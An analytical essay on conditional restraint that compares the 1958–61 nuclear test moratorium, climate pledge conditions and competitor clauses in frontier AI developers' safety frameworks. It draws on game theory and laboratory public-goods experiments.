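# Conditional Restraint: Nuclear Test Moratoria, Climate Pledges and What They Show About AI Safety Commitments

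## What it means to hold back on condition that a rival does

Conditional restraint means holding back from something one could do, on stated conditions about what others do. Governments have made such promises about nuclear weapons tests since 1958 and related promises about greenhouse gas emissions since 2009. More recently, some frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have written conditional restraint into their safety policies.

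On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, decreed that the country would stop testing atomic and hydrogen weapons. It called on the United States and Britain, then the only other nuclear powers, to do the same. If they went on testing, the Soviet government would be "free to act" as its security required. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, repeated this condition in August in answers to the newspaper Pravda. *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Arkadev, 1958) forwarded those answers to the United Nations.

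In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, revised its policy for deciding what precautions a dangerous model needs. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", though it would take some steps first.

The Soviet Union and OpenAI were both already holding back, and both kept the option to stop doing so depending on what a rival did. Neither promised to use that option, since "free to act" and "may" only express permission. But the Soviet Union gave up nuclear testing entirely for as long as its promise lasted, while OpenAI continues to build and release models and commits only to a level of precaution.

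A party can also halt unconditionally, on terms that concern only itself. In 2026 OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, citing the state of its own safeguards. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that OpenAI said the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

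A treaty legally binds its parties to one another. A moratorium is a suspension that a party declares without such a treaty, so a government that ends one may look bad but breaks no contract. A threat alone does not commit the party making it to any restraint. If Khrushchev had only threatened to double Soviet testing in response to a new American series, he would not have given up any tests.

### Warheads, climate plans and safety frameworks

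States test warheads to learn whether a design works and to improve the next one. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of Cold War nuclear cooperation, quotes a March 1958 Pentagon memorandum on what the United States had gained from testing. The deputy secretary of defense said the United States led in explosive yield for a given weight, in efficient use of nuclear material and possibly in knowledge of weapons effects. He expected further testing on both sides to narrow that lead. President Eisenhower gave Khrushchev a milder explanation, saying that the United States was testing to develop defensive weapons and to reduce fallout.

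Each side also tested in cycles. It prepared a series of tests, carried it out, studied the data and prepared the next, so the starting date of a halt favored one side. The Soviet Union announced its own halt just after finishing a series and just before an American series was due.

Until 1958 both superpowers routinely tested in the atmosphere. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the superpowers and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, and Khrushchev (1958), in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, cited an appeal against testing by 9,235 academics in 44 countries. An underground explosion keeps most of its fallout in the rock and is harder to detect from abroad. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers. Weapons development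 continued underground, and the National Security Archive notes that the treaty made tests there routine.

A climate pledge commits a government to restraining its country's emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its target in a national climate plan, officially called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The Agreement requires every party to submit a plan and renew it every five years, but leaves the size of the target to each government. Many developing countries split their plans into an unconditional part, which they intend to carry out with their own means, and a conditional part, which depends on foreign support.

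An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which level of capability. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires sufficient safeguards before release. A model is "Critical" if it could open new routes, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

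OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The sentence about rivals is in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can change it on its own. The company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

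### Four kinds of condition

A condition's trigger is the event that activates it under the text of the promise. Under an *entry condition*, the restraint begins only if others begin too. In December 1957 the Soviet Union proposed that the nuclear powers commit to ending tests by 1 January. No halt began. In a later appeal, summarized in the newspaper report *APPEAL BY RUSSIA*, the Supreme Soviet complained that Britain and the United States had expressed no readiness to make that commitment.

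A *lapse condition* allows restraint already in force to end if a rival acts in a specified way. For example, in August 1959, when neither side was testing, the Soviet government resolved not to resume nuclear tests. It would be free of this pledge "only in the case of resumption" by the Western powers, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *ATOM TESTS*.

Under an *increase condition*, a party does more than its basic pledge if others make a comparable effort. Around the time of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level by 2020, and offered 30 percent if other countries did their share. A *payment condition* makes action depend on finance, technology or other support. In its 2016 climate plan, Indonesia set a target of cutting emissions to 29 percent below the projected level by 2030 on its own, and up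 to 41 percent below with international help.

| Condition | Trigger | Result if others disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Others begin too | The restraint never starts |
| Lapse | A rival does the named act | The restraint may end altogether |
| Increase | Others make a comparable effort | The basic pledge stands |
| Payment | Support arrives | The supported part does not happen; any unconditional part stands |

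Suppose every other country had fallen short of what the European Union asked. Under the increase condition, the Union would still have been committed to 20 percent, and the world would have lost the extra ten points. If the Union had instead promised 30 percent and kept the right to drop the whole target when others fell short, the same shortfall could have reduced its commitment to zero.

The safer form also gives a rival less reason to act. A country that ignores an increase condition misses the extra cut but still benefits from the basic one, whereas a country that triggers a lapse condition may lose all of the other side's restraint. Failure is also less visible under an increase condition, because the party that made the offer can keep to its basic cut without announcing anything.

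Real promises do not always fit a single category. The Soviet decree of March 1958 had the form of a lapse condition, since the halt came first and could end later. But the trigger for ending it was continued Western testing, and the next American series was already scheduled. Eisenhower complained with some reason, in a letter McDonnell quotes, that Moscow had put the halt in "bold headlines" and the right to test again in "small type". When the trigger is something the rival is already doing, a lapse condition works almost like an entry condition, and McDonnell summarizes the Soviet move as a halt conditional on American and British agreement.

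The American offer that followed on 22 August 1958 also had two terms. The United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations began, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union", as Eisenhower (1958) recalled in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

### Two games

Whether a condition helps depends on what the parties want. Game theory has two small models for this. In each, A and B choose whether to hold back or break away without seeing the other's choice. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

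**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks away** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by breaking away and 3 by holding back. If B breaks away, A gets 2 by also breaking away and 1 by holding back alone. A therefore does better by breaking away in either case. The same is true for B, so both break away and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Better information would not change this, because A would still gain by breaking away even if it knew for certain that B would hold back.

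**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A breaks away** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The 3 and the 4 have changed places, so joint restraint is now the best result for each player. A wants to hold back if B holds back and to break away if B breaks away. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

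Suppose the payoffs are amounts and A estimates the chance that B will hold back as *p*. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A. Breaking away is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when *p* is above one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, *p* must be above four fifths. Two parties can therefore both sincerely prefer a joint halt and still fail to get one, merely because each thinks holding back alone would be ruinous.

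A lapse condition can help by showing B that A intends to hold back as long as B does, which should make B more confident. It also limits A's loss, since A can resume once it discovers that B has stopped holding back. If that raises A's payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.5, the confidence A needs in B falls from one half to one third. Verification, or checking whether the other party has kept its side, also limits the loss because A finds out sooner. None of this is enough in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because B takes the gain before A can respond.

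The condition also creates a risk that one defector will lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once, a case that *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes in its analysis of competitor clauses. A company might also wrongly conclude that a rival's safeguards are weaker, because outsiders find them very hard to judge. In an assurance game with several players, one such mistake could end restraint that every player wanted to keep.

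It therefore matters a good deal which game the parties believe they are in. A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game will offer reassurance to a rival that means to exploit it. The opposite mistake is just as harmful. A government convinced that its rival will break away regardless may prepare a breakout, a sudden return to the restrained activity to gain a head start, and so create the danger it feared. Inspectors can help reduce doubt about the other side, but if that side gains more by breaking away, someone has to change the payoffs.

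In practice the parties may not know their own payoffs. The Federation of American Scientists' *CESSATION OF NUCLEAR TESTS* (1958) recorded Washington's immediate objection that the Soviet decree offered no assurance against cheating. That objection seems to describe an assurance game with too little assurance. Yet at a White House meeting on 18 August, by McDonnell's account, Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether a pause would even benefit the United States. Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles thought a suspension would hurt the country militarily unless political gains outweighed the harm. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought a pause would favor the United States because it was ahead. If the military harm Quarles expected outweighed the political gains, the United States would prefer continued testing by both sides to a joint halt, and neither game would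 apply.

OpenAI's stated position fits an assurance game. According to InfoCom, the company argues that common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting those that take more precautions at a disadvantage. This may well be sincere, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same, since it also gains when rivals hold back. How a party acts once it is confident that a rival is holding back is much better evidence of its motives than how it describes them.

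### Three questions for each case

When a conditional promise ends, it is tempting to assume that the condition ended it. Three questions guard against this.

Whether a rival's conduct has met the trigger depends on the wording of the promise, and often the party that made the promise also interprets the wording. This was easy to settle in 1958, because nobody disputed that the United States was testing. Khrushchev counted more than thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July. OpenAI's trigger is met only if OpenAI itself judges that a rival's system is "high-risk" and that its safeguards are not "comparable".

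A party that has been released from a pledge does not always act on the release. By the end of August 1958 Khrushchev had declared that Western tests "release the Soviet Union from the obligation" it had taken on, but a state can claim such a release long before it sets off a bomb, or without ever doing so.

Conditional restraint can end for reasons unrelated to its stated condition. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and McDonnell attributes the collapse of the moratorium to the Berlin crisis, the dispute over inspections and a shift on both sides toward short-term advantage. None of these was a trigger in the Soviet pledge of 1959. The condition may also explain very little when restraint lasts, because a state that sees nothing to gain from another test will keep its moratorium whatever its rivals do.

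## When the threat to resume keeps a rival restrained

A threat to respond to a breach cannot sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but rival governments and companies usually face each other more than once. A country that halts its nuclear tests this year has to decide again next year, when it knows something about what its rival did in the meantime. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament in which 14 strategies by leading game theorists played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Anatol Rapoport's entry, *tit-for-tat*, won. It shows restraint in the first round, much like the first steps that the psychologist Charles Osgood urged governments to take, and then copies the other player's previous move.

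The argument that this kind of reciprocity can keep two rivals restrained without a treaty has four premises. First, the parties keep meeting, with no final round that both can foresee. If both knew that the tenth round was the last, no threat could deter a breach in it, so both would break away. Neither would then have anything to threaten in the ninth round, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Second, each party can see when the other has broken away. Third, the response hurts, and the party threatening it is willing to carry it out. A player in a prisoner's dilemma is always willing, but a government with no use for further tests can hardly deter anyone by threatening to hold one. Fourth, the future matters enough to each party that the later losses outweigh the immediate gain.

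How much is enough follows from the payoffs. Let T be what a party gets in a round when it breaks away alone, R what each gets when both hold back, and P what each gets when neither does. Let *d* be the weight a party puts on the next round compared with this one. An impatient government has a low *d*, and so does one that expects the rivalry to end soon. Suppose both sides promise to hold back until the other breaks away, and after that to break away for good. Holding back is then worth R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). Breaking away is worth T once and P ever after, or T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Holding back pays at least as well when

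*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold for *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value, holding back and breaking away are each worth 6. If *d* is 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and breaking away 9. If *d* is 0.4, breaking away is worth more, 5.67 compared with 5.

Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but not certain, because a party still loses by holding back against a rival that always breaks away. Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If holding back alone has a payoff of 0, then at *d* = 0.6 a party should keep the conditional promise only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. At *d* = 0.8 a chance of one in seven is enough, while at *d* = 0.5 the party would have to be certain. Patience therefore both makes the threat effective and lowers the trust each side needs at the start.

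### Delay and head starts

The calculation so far assumes the response comes one round after the breach. If the breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, the party that broke away collects T in each of them before the payoff drops to P. The condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the same payoffs and *k* = 4, *d* must be at least about 0.84 instead of 0.5. If a round lasts three months, a party with a *d* of 0.84 values a payoff a year away about half as much as the same payoff today.

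A government that learns of a foreign test within days may still need months to prepare its own, and that delay weakens deterrence as much as taking months to detect the test would. Keeping a test site ready therefore makes the threat to resume more effective. But it also makes a breakout easier, and a rival that sees the preparations cannot easily tell whether they are meant for deterrence or for a breakout.

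A breakout weakens the threat to resume if it gives the party that broke away a lasting head start. In the basic calculation, both sides get P in each round after the response, and that party keeps only its early gain. If a head start adds 1 to each of its later rounds, they are worth 2, and the threshold for *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it adds 2, each later round is worth 3, as much as under mutual restraint. No *d* below 1 is then high enough to deter the breach, because the party gains at first and loses nothing later.

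| Rounds until the response begins | *d* needed with no head start | *d* needed if the head start adds 1 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Nobody knows the precise values of T, R or P for a real moratorium, but the numbers are useful for comparing arrangements. Cutting the delay from eight rounds to four helps a little, while cutting it from four to one helps a great deal.

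If the parties give the future too little weight for the threat to resume to restrain them, they can try to make a breach less attractive. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) includes offering hostages for performance among the extensions of the basic game. A hostage is anything valuable that a party forfeits if it breaks its word, such as a deposit. If a party that breaks its word immediately forfeits a hostage worth 1, T falls from 5 to 4 and the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

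### False alarms

Permanent retaliation is the harshest response available, so it requires the least patience from the two sides to work. It is also a terrible policy when either side can misjudge the other. If each round carries a 5 percent chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has stopped complying, restraint has a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty rounds, even if both sides comply throughout.

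Tit-for-tat is milder, but two players who both use it also have trouble with errors. If A breaks away once by accident, B copies this in the next round while A holds back. Then A copies B, and the two take turns punishing each other until another error either restores restraint on both sides or sets both breaking away at once. Uninterrupted restraint would give each side 3 a round. If errors are rare but never stop, each averages 2.25 in the long run, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin.

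One remedy is to overlook some breaches, a strategy that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied under the name *generous tit-for-tat*. Against strict tit-for-tat, a party that breaches once and then returns to restraint gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next. If its rival forgives a quarter of the time, the expected loss falls to 2.25. With *d* at 0.9, that loss is worth 2.03 in the first round, just enough to deter the breach. At that rate of forgiveness, an accidental breach leads to three retaliations on average before both sides return to restraint. Forgiving half the time would reduce the average to one, but the expected loss would fall to 1.5, too little to deter deliberate breaches.

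The other remedy is contrition, in which a player that knows it defected by mistake accepts the punishment without responding, so the conflict ends after one retaliation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these remedies using tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. Once the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more quickly.

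Those errors were slips in carrying out a choice, whereas a false alarm is a mistake about what the other side did. A government that never tested has nothing to be contrite about, and to it the rival's retaliation looks like an unprovoked breach. Generosity is therefore more useful than contrition against false alarms, and better evidence also helps. But waiting for that evidence delays retaliation, and the longer the delay, the more patient the parties must be for deterrence to work. A party that wants to respond both quickly and with confidence will have to pay for better instruments.

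### More than two parties

Some promises lapse if any one of several rivals breaks away. Suppose each rival complies with probability 0.95 in each round, and that all their decisions are independent. The probability that every rival complies in a single round is then 0.90 with two rivals, 0.77 with five and 0.60 with ten. With ten rivals, the probability that all comply through two rounds is 0.36.

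The promise is much more likely to survive if it lapses only when at least two of the ten countries break away. Its probability of surviving a round is then 0.91. But each country can now hope that its own breach will be the one the others tolerate. The calculation also assumes that countries breach independently, which is generous, since a breach by one may give another a reason to follow.

Retaliation is harder to target in a larger group. When one of two parties breaks a moratorium, the other can resume testing and hurt only the offender. In a group of eleven, resuming also hurts the nine others that kept their word, and they see the party that resumes as a second offender. A promise among many parties therefore works better if the response can hurt the offender alone, for example through a trade measure.

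### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

The threshold describes what a self-interested party should do if it knows the payoffs. Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people actually make their restraint depend on other people's, mostly using public goods games. These are prisoner's dilemmas with several players, each of whom can contribute a little or a lot.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each student earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything, 20 if nobody contributed, and 44 if they kept everything while the other three contributed everything. Because a contributed token returned only 0.4 to the giver, contributing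 it cost them 0.6, whatever the others did.

Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll later decided whose table counted for real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half the students, 22 of 44, gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen entered zero on every line. Six raised their contributions until the others gave about half of their tokens and then lowered them, and three fitted none of these patterns.

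Only four students matched the others' contributions exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less, and just 12 percent of the entries in their tables were above what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues thought this could explain why contributions shrink in nearly every public goods experiment with repeated rounds. Free riders pull the average down, and conditional cooperators respond by giving slightly less than that average, which lowers it again in the next round.

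A larger experiment separated these two causes. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the same kind of table, play ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and report what they expected others to give. Based on their tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Using simulations, Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that people's tendency to match others' contributions only partly is enough to produce the decline, even in a group with no free riders.

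Even slight undercutting shrinks contributions over time. If everyone gives 90 percent of what the others gave in the last round, contributions that start at 10 tokens each fall to 3.9 by the tenth round. Governments that each promise to do *almost* as much as the rest could likewise do less and less, even if none of them cheats. A fixed minimum, such as the basic pledge under an increase condition, stops the decline.

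Later studies have found much the same pattern. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperators were again the most common type, free riders were frequent, and people who gave a fixed positive amount regardless of others were very rare. Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia to the one Fischbacher and colleagues had found in Switzerland, but the mix of other types differed.

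The meaning of this pattern is much less settled. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment in which 845 people in Lausanne filled in the table twice, once for a group of humans and once for a group of computers that contributed at random. Nobody benefits when a person gives tokens to a computer. Yet 69 percent cooperated conditionally with the computers, compared with 76 percent with humans. Only 7 percent matched the humans and gave the computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should do.

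One likely explanation is that many participants misread the payoffs and thought their best choice depended on what the others gave, mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game. Another is that people cooperate out of habit, even where it makes no sense. Either way, the usual figure of 50 to 60 percent is a poor measure of how many people reciprocate out of fairness.

Some evidence still suggests that incentives matter. Baader, Gächter and colleagues varied the payoffs and found more conditional cooperation when defecting gained a person less and when it hurt the other player more. They concluded that conditional cooperation is not a fixed trait. The first effect is consistent with the threshold, since a smaller T − R makes restraint easier to sustain.

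### Offers that cannot be broken

In the experiments so far, a player who had seen others contribute was always free to keep the money. Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested what happens when a conditional offer is binding. In the experiment, 195 participants played in fixed groups of five for 20 periods. In each period, each person had 10 points and could keep or contribute all of them. Each contribution gave 6 points to every member of the group. Members of some groups chose whether to contribute. In other groups, each person told a computer how many of the other members had to contribute before he or she would. The computer then found the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's terms and collected their points.

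If three people each require two others to contribute and the remaining two refuse outright, the three contribute. If the three each require three others, nobody contributes. Requiring all four others is completely safe, because a person then contributes only if everyone does, in which case each receives 30 points instead of 10.

Over the last ten periods, groups with binding offers contributed 93 percent of the time, and groups with ordinary voluntary giving 60 percent. In a harder version, each person had a one-in-five chance of getting no benefit from the project, and nobody knew which of the others would get none. Those who did benefit contributed 81 percent of the time with binding offers and 53 percent with voluntary giving. Voluntary contributions fell over time in both versions. Even with binding offers, contributions in the harder version dropped sharply in the final periods, partly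 because some people tried to free ride and caused the whole arrangement to collapse.

Only eight groups used binding offers and seven used voluntary giving in the simpler version. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) also report significantly higher contributions with binding offers in their published test, *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. In a later design, described in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, people could offer to give a chosen amount if the group's total reached a certain level. When everyone knew the payoffs, in almost 80 percent of outcomes no member could have done better without another doing worse.

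These offers are entry conditions enforced by a computer, which monitors every contribution, acts at once and prevents anyone from taking the others' contributions without giving their own. This removes both the detection delay and the risk of breakout, and a moratorium has no equivalent. The experiments are good evidence that people will accept a condition when it protects them from being the only one to contribute, but weak evidence for lapse conditions, where the protection comes after the breach.

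### From students to states

Results from these experiments may not apply to governments and companies. The students played for twenty or thirty dollars, whereas a government can lose a war and a company can go out of business. Governments and companies also make decisions through people who disagree, often about the payoffs themselves, while the experimenter gives every student the payoffs on a sheet of paper. In most of the experiments the players were anonymous strangers, but the leaders of rival states know a great deal about each other.

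The objection is right that the results from Zurich and Lausanne cannot show what share of states are conditional cooperators. But the case for reciprocity does not depend on that share, because the threshold assumes only self-interest. Even if hardly anyone reciprocates out of fairness, a selfish party with a high enough *d* should hold back when it faces a quick and painful response. The finding about decay also carries over to states, because contributions fall when parties follow a rule of giving slightly less than others, whoever they are and whatever their motives.

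There is less direct evidence about states, but it supports the same conclusion. McDonnell compared three attempts at nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union: Eisenhower's 1955 offer of mutual overflights, which Moscow rejected within weeks; the 1958 test moratorium; and the mid-1960s understanding on nuclear sharing within NATO that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cooperation was more likely to start and to last when leaders took a long view, when cheating was hard to conceal, and when neither side expected the other to gain an advantage from it. The first two conditions match a high *d* and a short delay, and the third is close to the worry about head starts. McDonnell also advises governments to involve few countries and to make inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that they become spying.

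Three cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. McDonnell drew on theories of cooperation as well as on the history, so the agreement between the conclusions and those theories is less independent than it looks. All three cases come from a single rivalry between two governments that expected to face each other for decades.

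## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and how it ended

Between 3 November 1958 and 1 September 1961, none of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held an ordinary nuclear weapons test, though no treaty required them to stop. The American and Soviet governments had each made a series of promises and revised the conditions as they went along. Checking these promises one by one shows that the stated condition usually did not decide what the government did next.

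### A halt in March, new tests in September

A year before the Soviet halt, a Japanese visitor suggested to Khrushchev that Moscow suspend testing for a year to prove its sincerity. According to the visitor's account, which the newspaper Press published in *Russian Plans* (1957), Khrushchev refused, saying that stopping unilaterally would slow Soviet atomic technology and look like weakness.

By March 1958 Khrushchev had changed his mind, or at least found a moment when a halt would sacrifice less. That month the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons program, announced six Soviet tests in nine days, as Press reported in *Atom Tests by Soviet* (1958). The Supreme Soviet issued its decree on 31 March. As Khrushchev later restated the release clause, it applied if other nuclear powers "continued tests of those weapons". In early April he sent Eisenhower a slightly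 wider version. According to the newspaper report *End of Nuclear Tests*, the Soviet Union would consider itself free if the others "refused to end tests". Under that wording, a Western refusal would have released the Soviet Union even before anyone tested another bomb.

In his reply, *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), Eisenhower argued that the real problem was "not the mere testing of weapons, but the weapons themselves". He also suggested that technicians from both sides start work at once on the controls a halt would need. On 9 May, Khrushchev agreed to a conference of experts, according to *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US government's arms control agency. The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that monitoring a test ban was technically feasible.

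Meanwhile the United States went ahead with Hardtack I, its long-planned test series in the South Pacific. The prospect of a moratorium led to more testing in the short run. McDonnell writes that Eisenhower ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to add tests to the series because he thought he might announce a pause afterward and wanted the laboratories to collect data while they still could. By the end of October, the Soviet government had counted some fifty American explosions since its own halt.

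The refusal to stop testing also hurt the United States diplomatically. In late April Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that as long as the United States insisted on its freedom to test, opposition to that position would shield the Soviet Union from pressure to accept American proposals. Eisenhower had worried about this for years. In 1954 he told the National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

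### One year, renewable

Eisenhower's counteroffer, made on 22 August in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), was a one-year suspension of testing that a Soviet test could end. He was prepared to extend it year by year, as part of a negotiated agreement, provided that at the start of each year "the agreed inspection system is installed and working effectively" and "satisfactory progress" was being made on major arms control measures of the kind Washington had long wanted.

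The offer therefore combined a lapse condition for the first year with something close to an entry condition for each later year. If nobody acted, the American halt would expire, whereas the halt under the Soviet decree would continue.

Eisenhower's advisers had considered how the length of the pause would look. Brigadier General A. J. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a suggestion to cut it to nine months, with the drawback that Washington would appear to be stopping only for as long as it needed to prepare its next series, for the middle of 1959. Khrushchev drew the same conclusion about a twelve-month pause, telling Pravda, in the replies that Arkadev forwarded, that a year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series. He dismissed the inspection condition as artificial and the disarmament condition as a reliable way to wreck the whole effort,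 since disarmament talks had gone nowhere for years. He accepted 31 October as the opening date for negotiations, which he thought would take two or three weeks. According to TIME, the negotiators had met 353 times by January 1962.

*Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* contains an earlier draft of the offer, in which the American pause began on 1 October. In the published version, the pause began with the talks, which left another month for testing that both superpowers used. The United States held another test series, Hardtack II, partly to find out how well seismographs could distinguish underground explosions from small earthquakes. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, and McDonnell counts 17 Soviet tests in September and October.

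Moscow blamed Western testing for its decision to resume. The condition in the March decree had certainly been met, so this first Soviet promise ended in the way its text allowed. But American tests had met that condition in April, and the Soviet Union waited five months before testing again. The condition cannot explain that delay. The usual interval between two test series, together with a wish to collect data before a longer halt, explains it better.

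On 30 October, the day before the talks opened, the Soviet government rejected the one-year suspension. In its statement, which Sobolev (1958) forwarded in *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, it claimed a right to go on testing "in a one-to-one ratio" until it had matched every American and British explosion since 31 March. By its own count, matching the American tests alone would take more than thirty further explosions.

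The Soviet tests of 1 and 3 November therefore broke no Soviet promise, but they did meet the lapse condition in the American offer. Eisenhower publicly denounced the tests on 7 November, although McDonnell writes that he overlooked them, and announced that they relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer". He nevertheless said that the United States would continue its suspension "for the time being" and would reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop testing as well.

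Eisenhower had reason to be patient. On 3 November he had remarked to Dulles that the rush up to the deadline had produced "more testing than thinking". The Soviet Union then stopped testing, although it had just claimed the right to thirty or more explosions. If Eisenhower had resumed testing as soon as his condition for doing so was met, the moratorium would probably have ended in its first week.

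### The promises become unequal

The talks soon ran into trouble over inspection. In January 1959 American officials concluded from Hardtack II data that underground tests would be harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. On 12 February Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that the Soviet Union would probably never sign an agreement acceptable to the United States. Propaganda had therefore "moved into the ascendency", he said, and the United States would now try to avoid blame for the talks' failure.

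Neither side wanted to be the one to end the halt, and in August 1959 both extended it. On the 26th the United States added two months to its original year, which took its suspension to 31 December. Two days later the Soviet government pledged not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, as the N.Z. Press Association reported. The pledge had no end date and set no conditions about inspection or disarmament, so Western testing was the only stated ground for resuming.

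American officials disliked this position. By October Dillon was warning against letting the talks continue past December without some decisive step, because the Soviet Union would then have a test ban in practice without any controls. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to test, but added that "we shall not resume nuclear weapons tests without announcing our intention in advance".

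McDonnell describes this as a policy of being free to test but continuing to abstain, and the United States did abstain from ordinary weapons tests. But Eisenhower promised only that, from January 1960, the United States would give notice before testing. He did not say how much notice, and he did not tie his restraint to any specific Soviet action. The day after he made this promise, the Soviet Union repeated its own pledge not to test unless the West did.

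### Secret experiments and French bombs

In October 1959 Eisenhower had also approved a series of secret experiments for the following January. Each would release nuclear energy equal to less than one pound of TNT, while weapons tests are measured in kilotons, each equal to about two million pounds. McDonnell, whose sources include a New York Times report from February 1987, finds it unclear what the experiments were for. They may have been meant to make weapons safer and more reliable, or to study whether a country could cheat by muffling an underground explosion. Eisenhower said in his December statement that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue, a phrase broad enough to cover these experiments.

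McDonnell thinks that the experiments violated at least the spirit of the moratorium. Whether they met the Soviet condition for resuming tests depends on whether a nuclear release that small counts as a weapons test. The Soviet pledge of August 1959 set no minimum yield, so a strict reader could say that the United States broke the moratorium twenty months before the Soviet Union did. But such a condition works only if the other side learns that it has been met, and no seismograph could have identified a release equivalent to a pound of TNT as a weapons test.

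France tested openly. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had set off four small bombs by 25 April 1961. France was a Western power and an American ally, but it had never joined the halt, and it could hardly "resume" testing when it had never tested before. The Soviet pledge could therefore be read as covering French tests or not, and Moscow could choose the interpretation.

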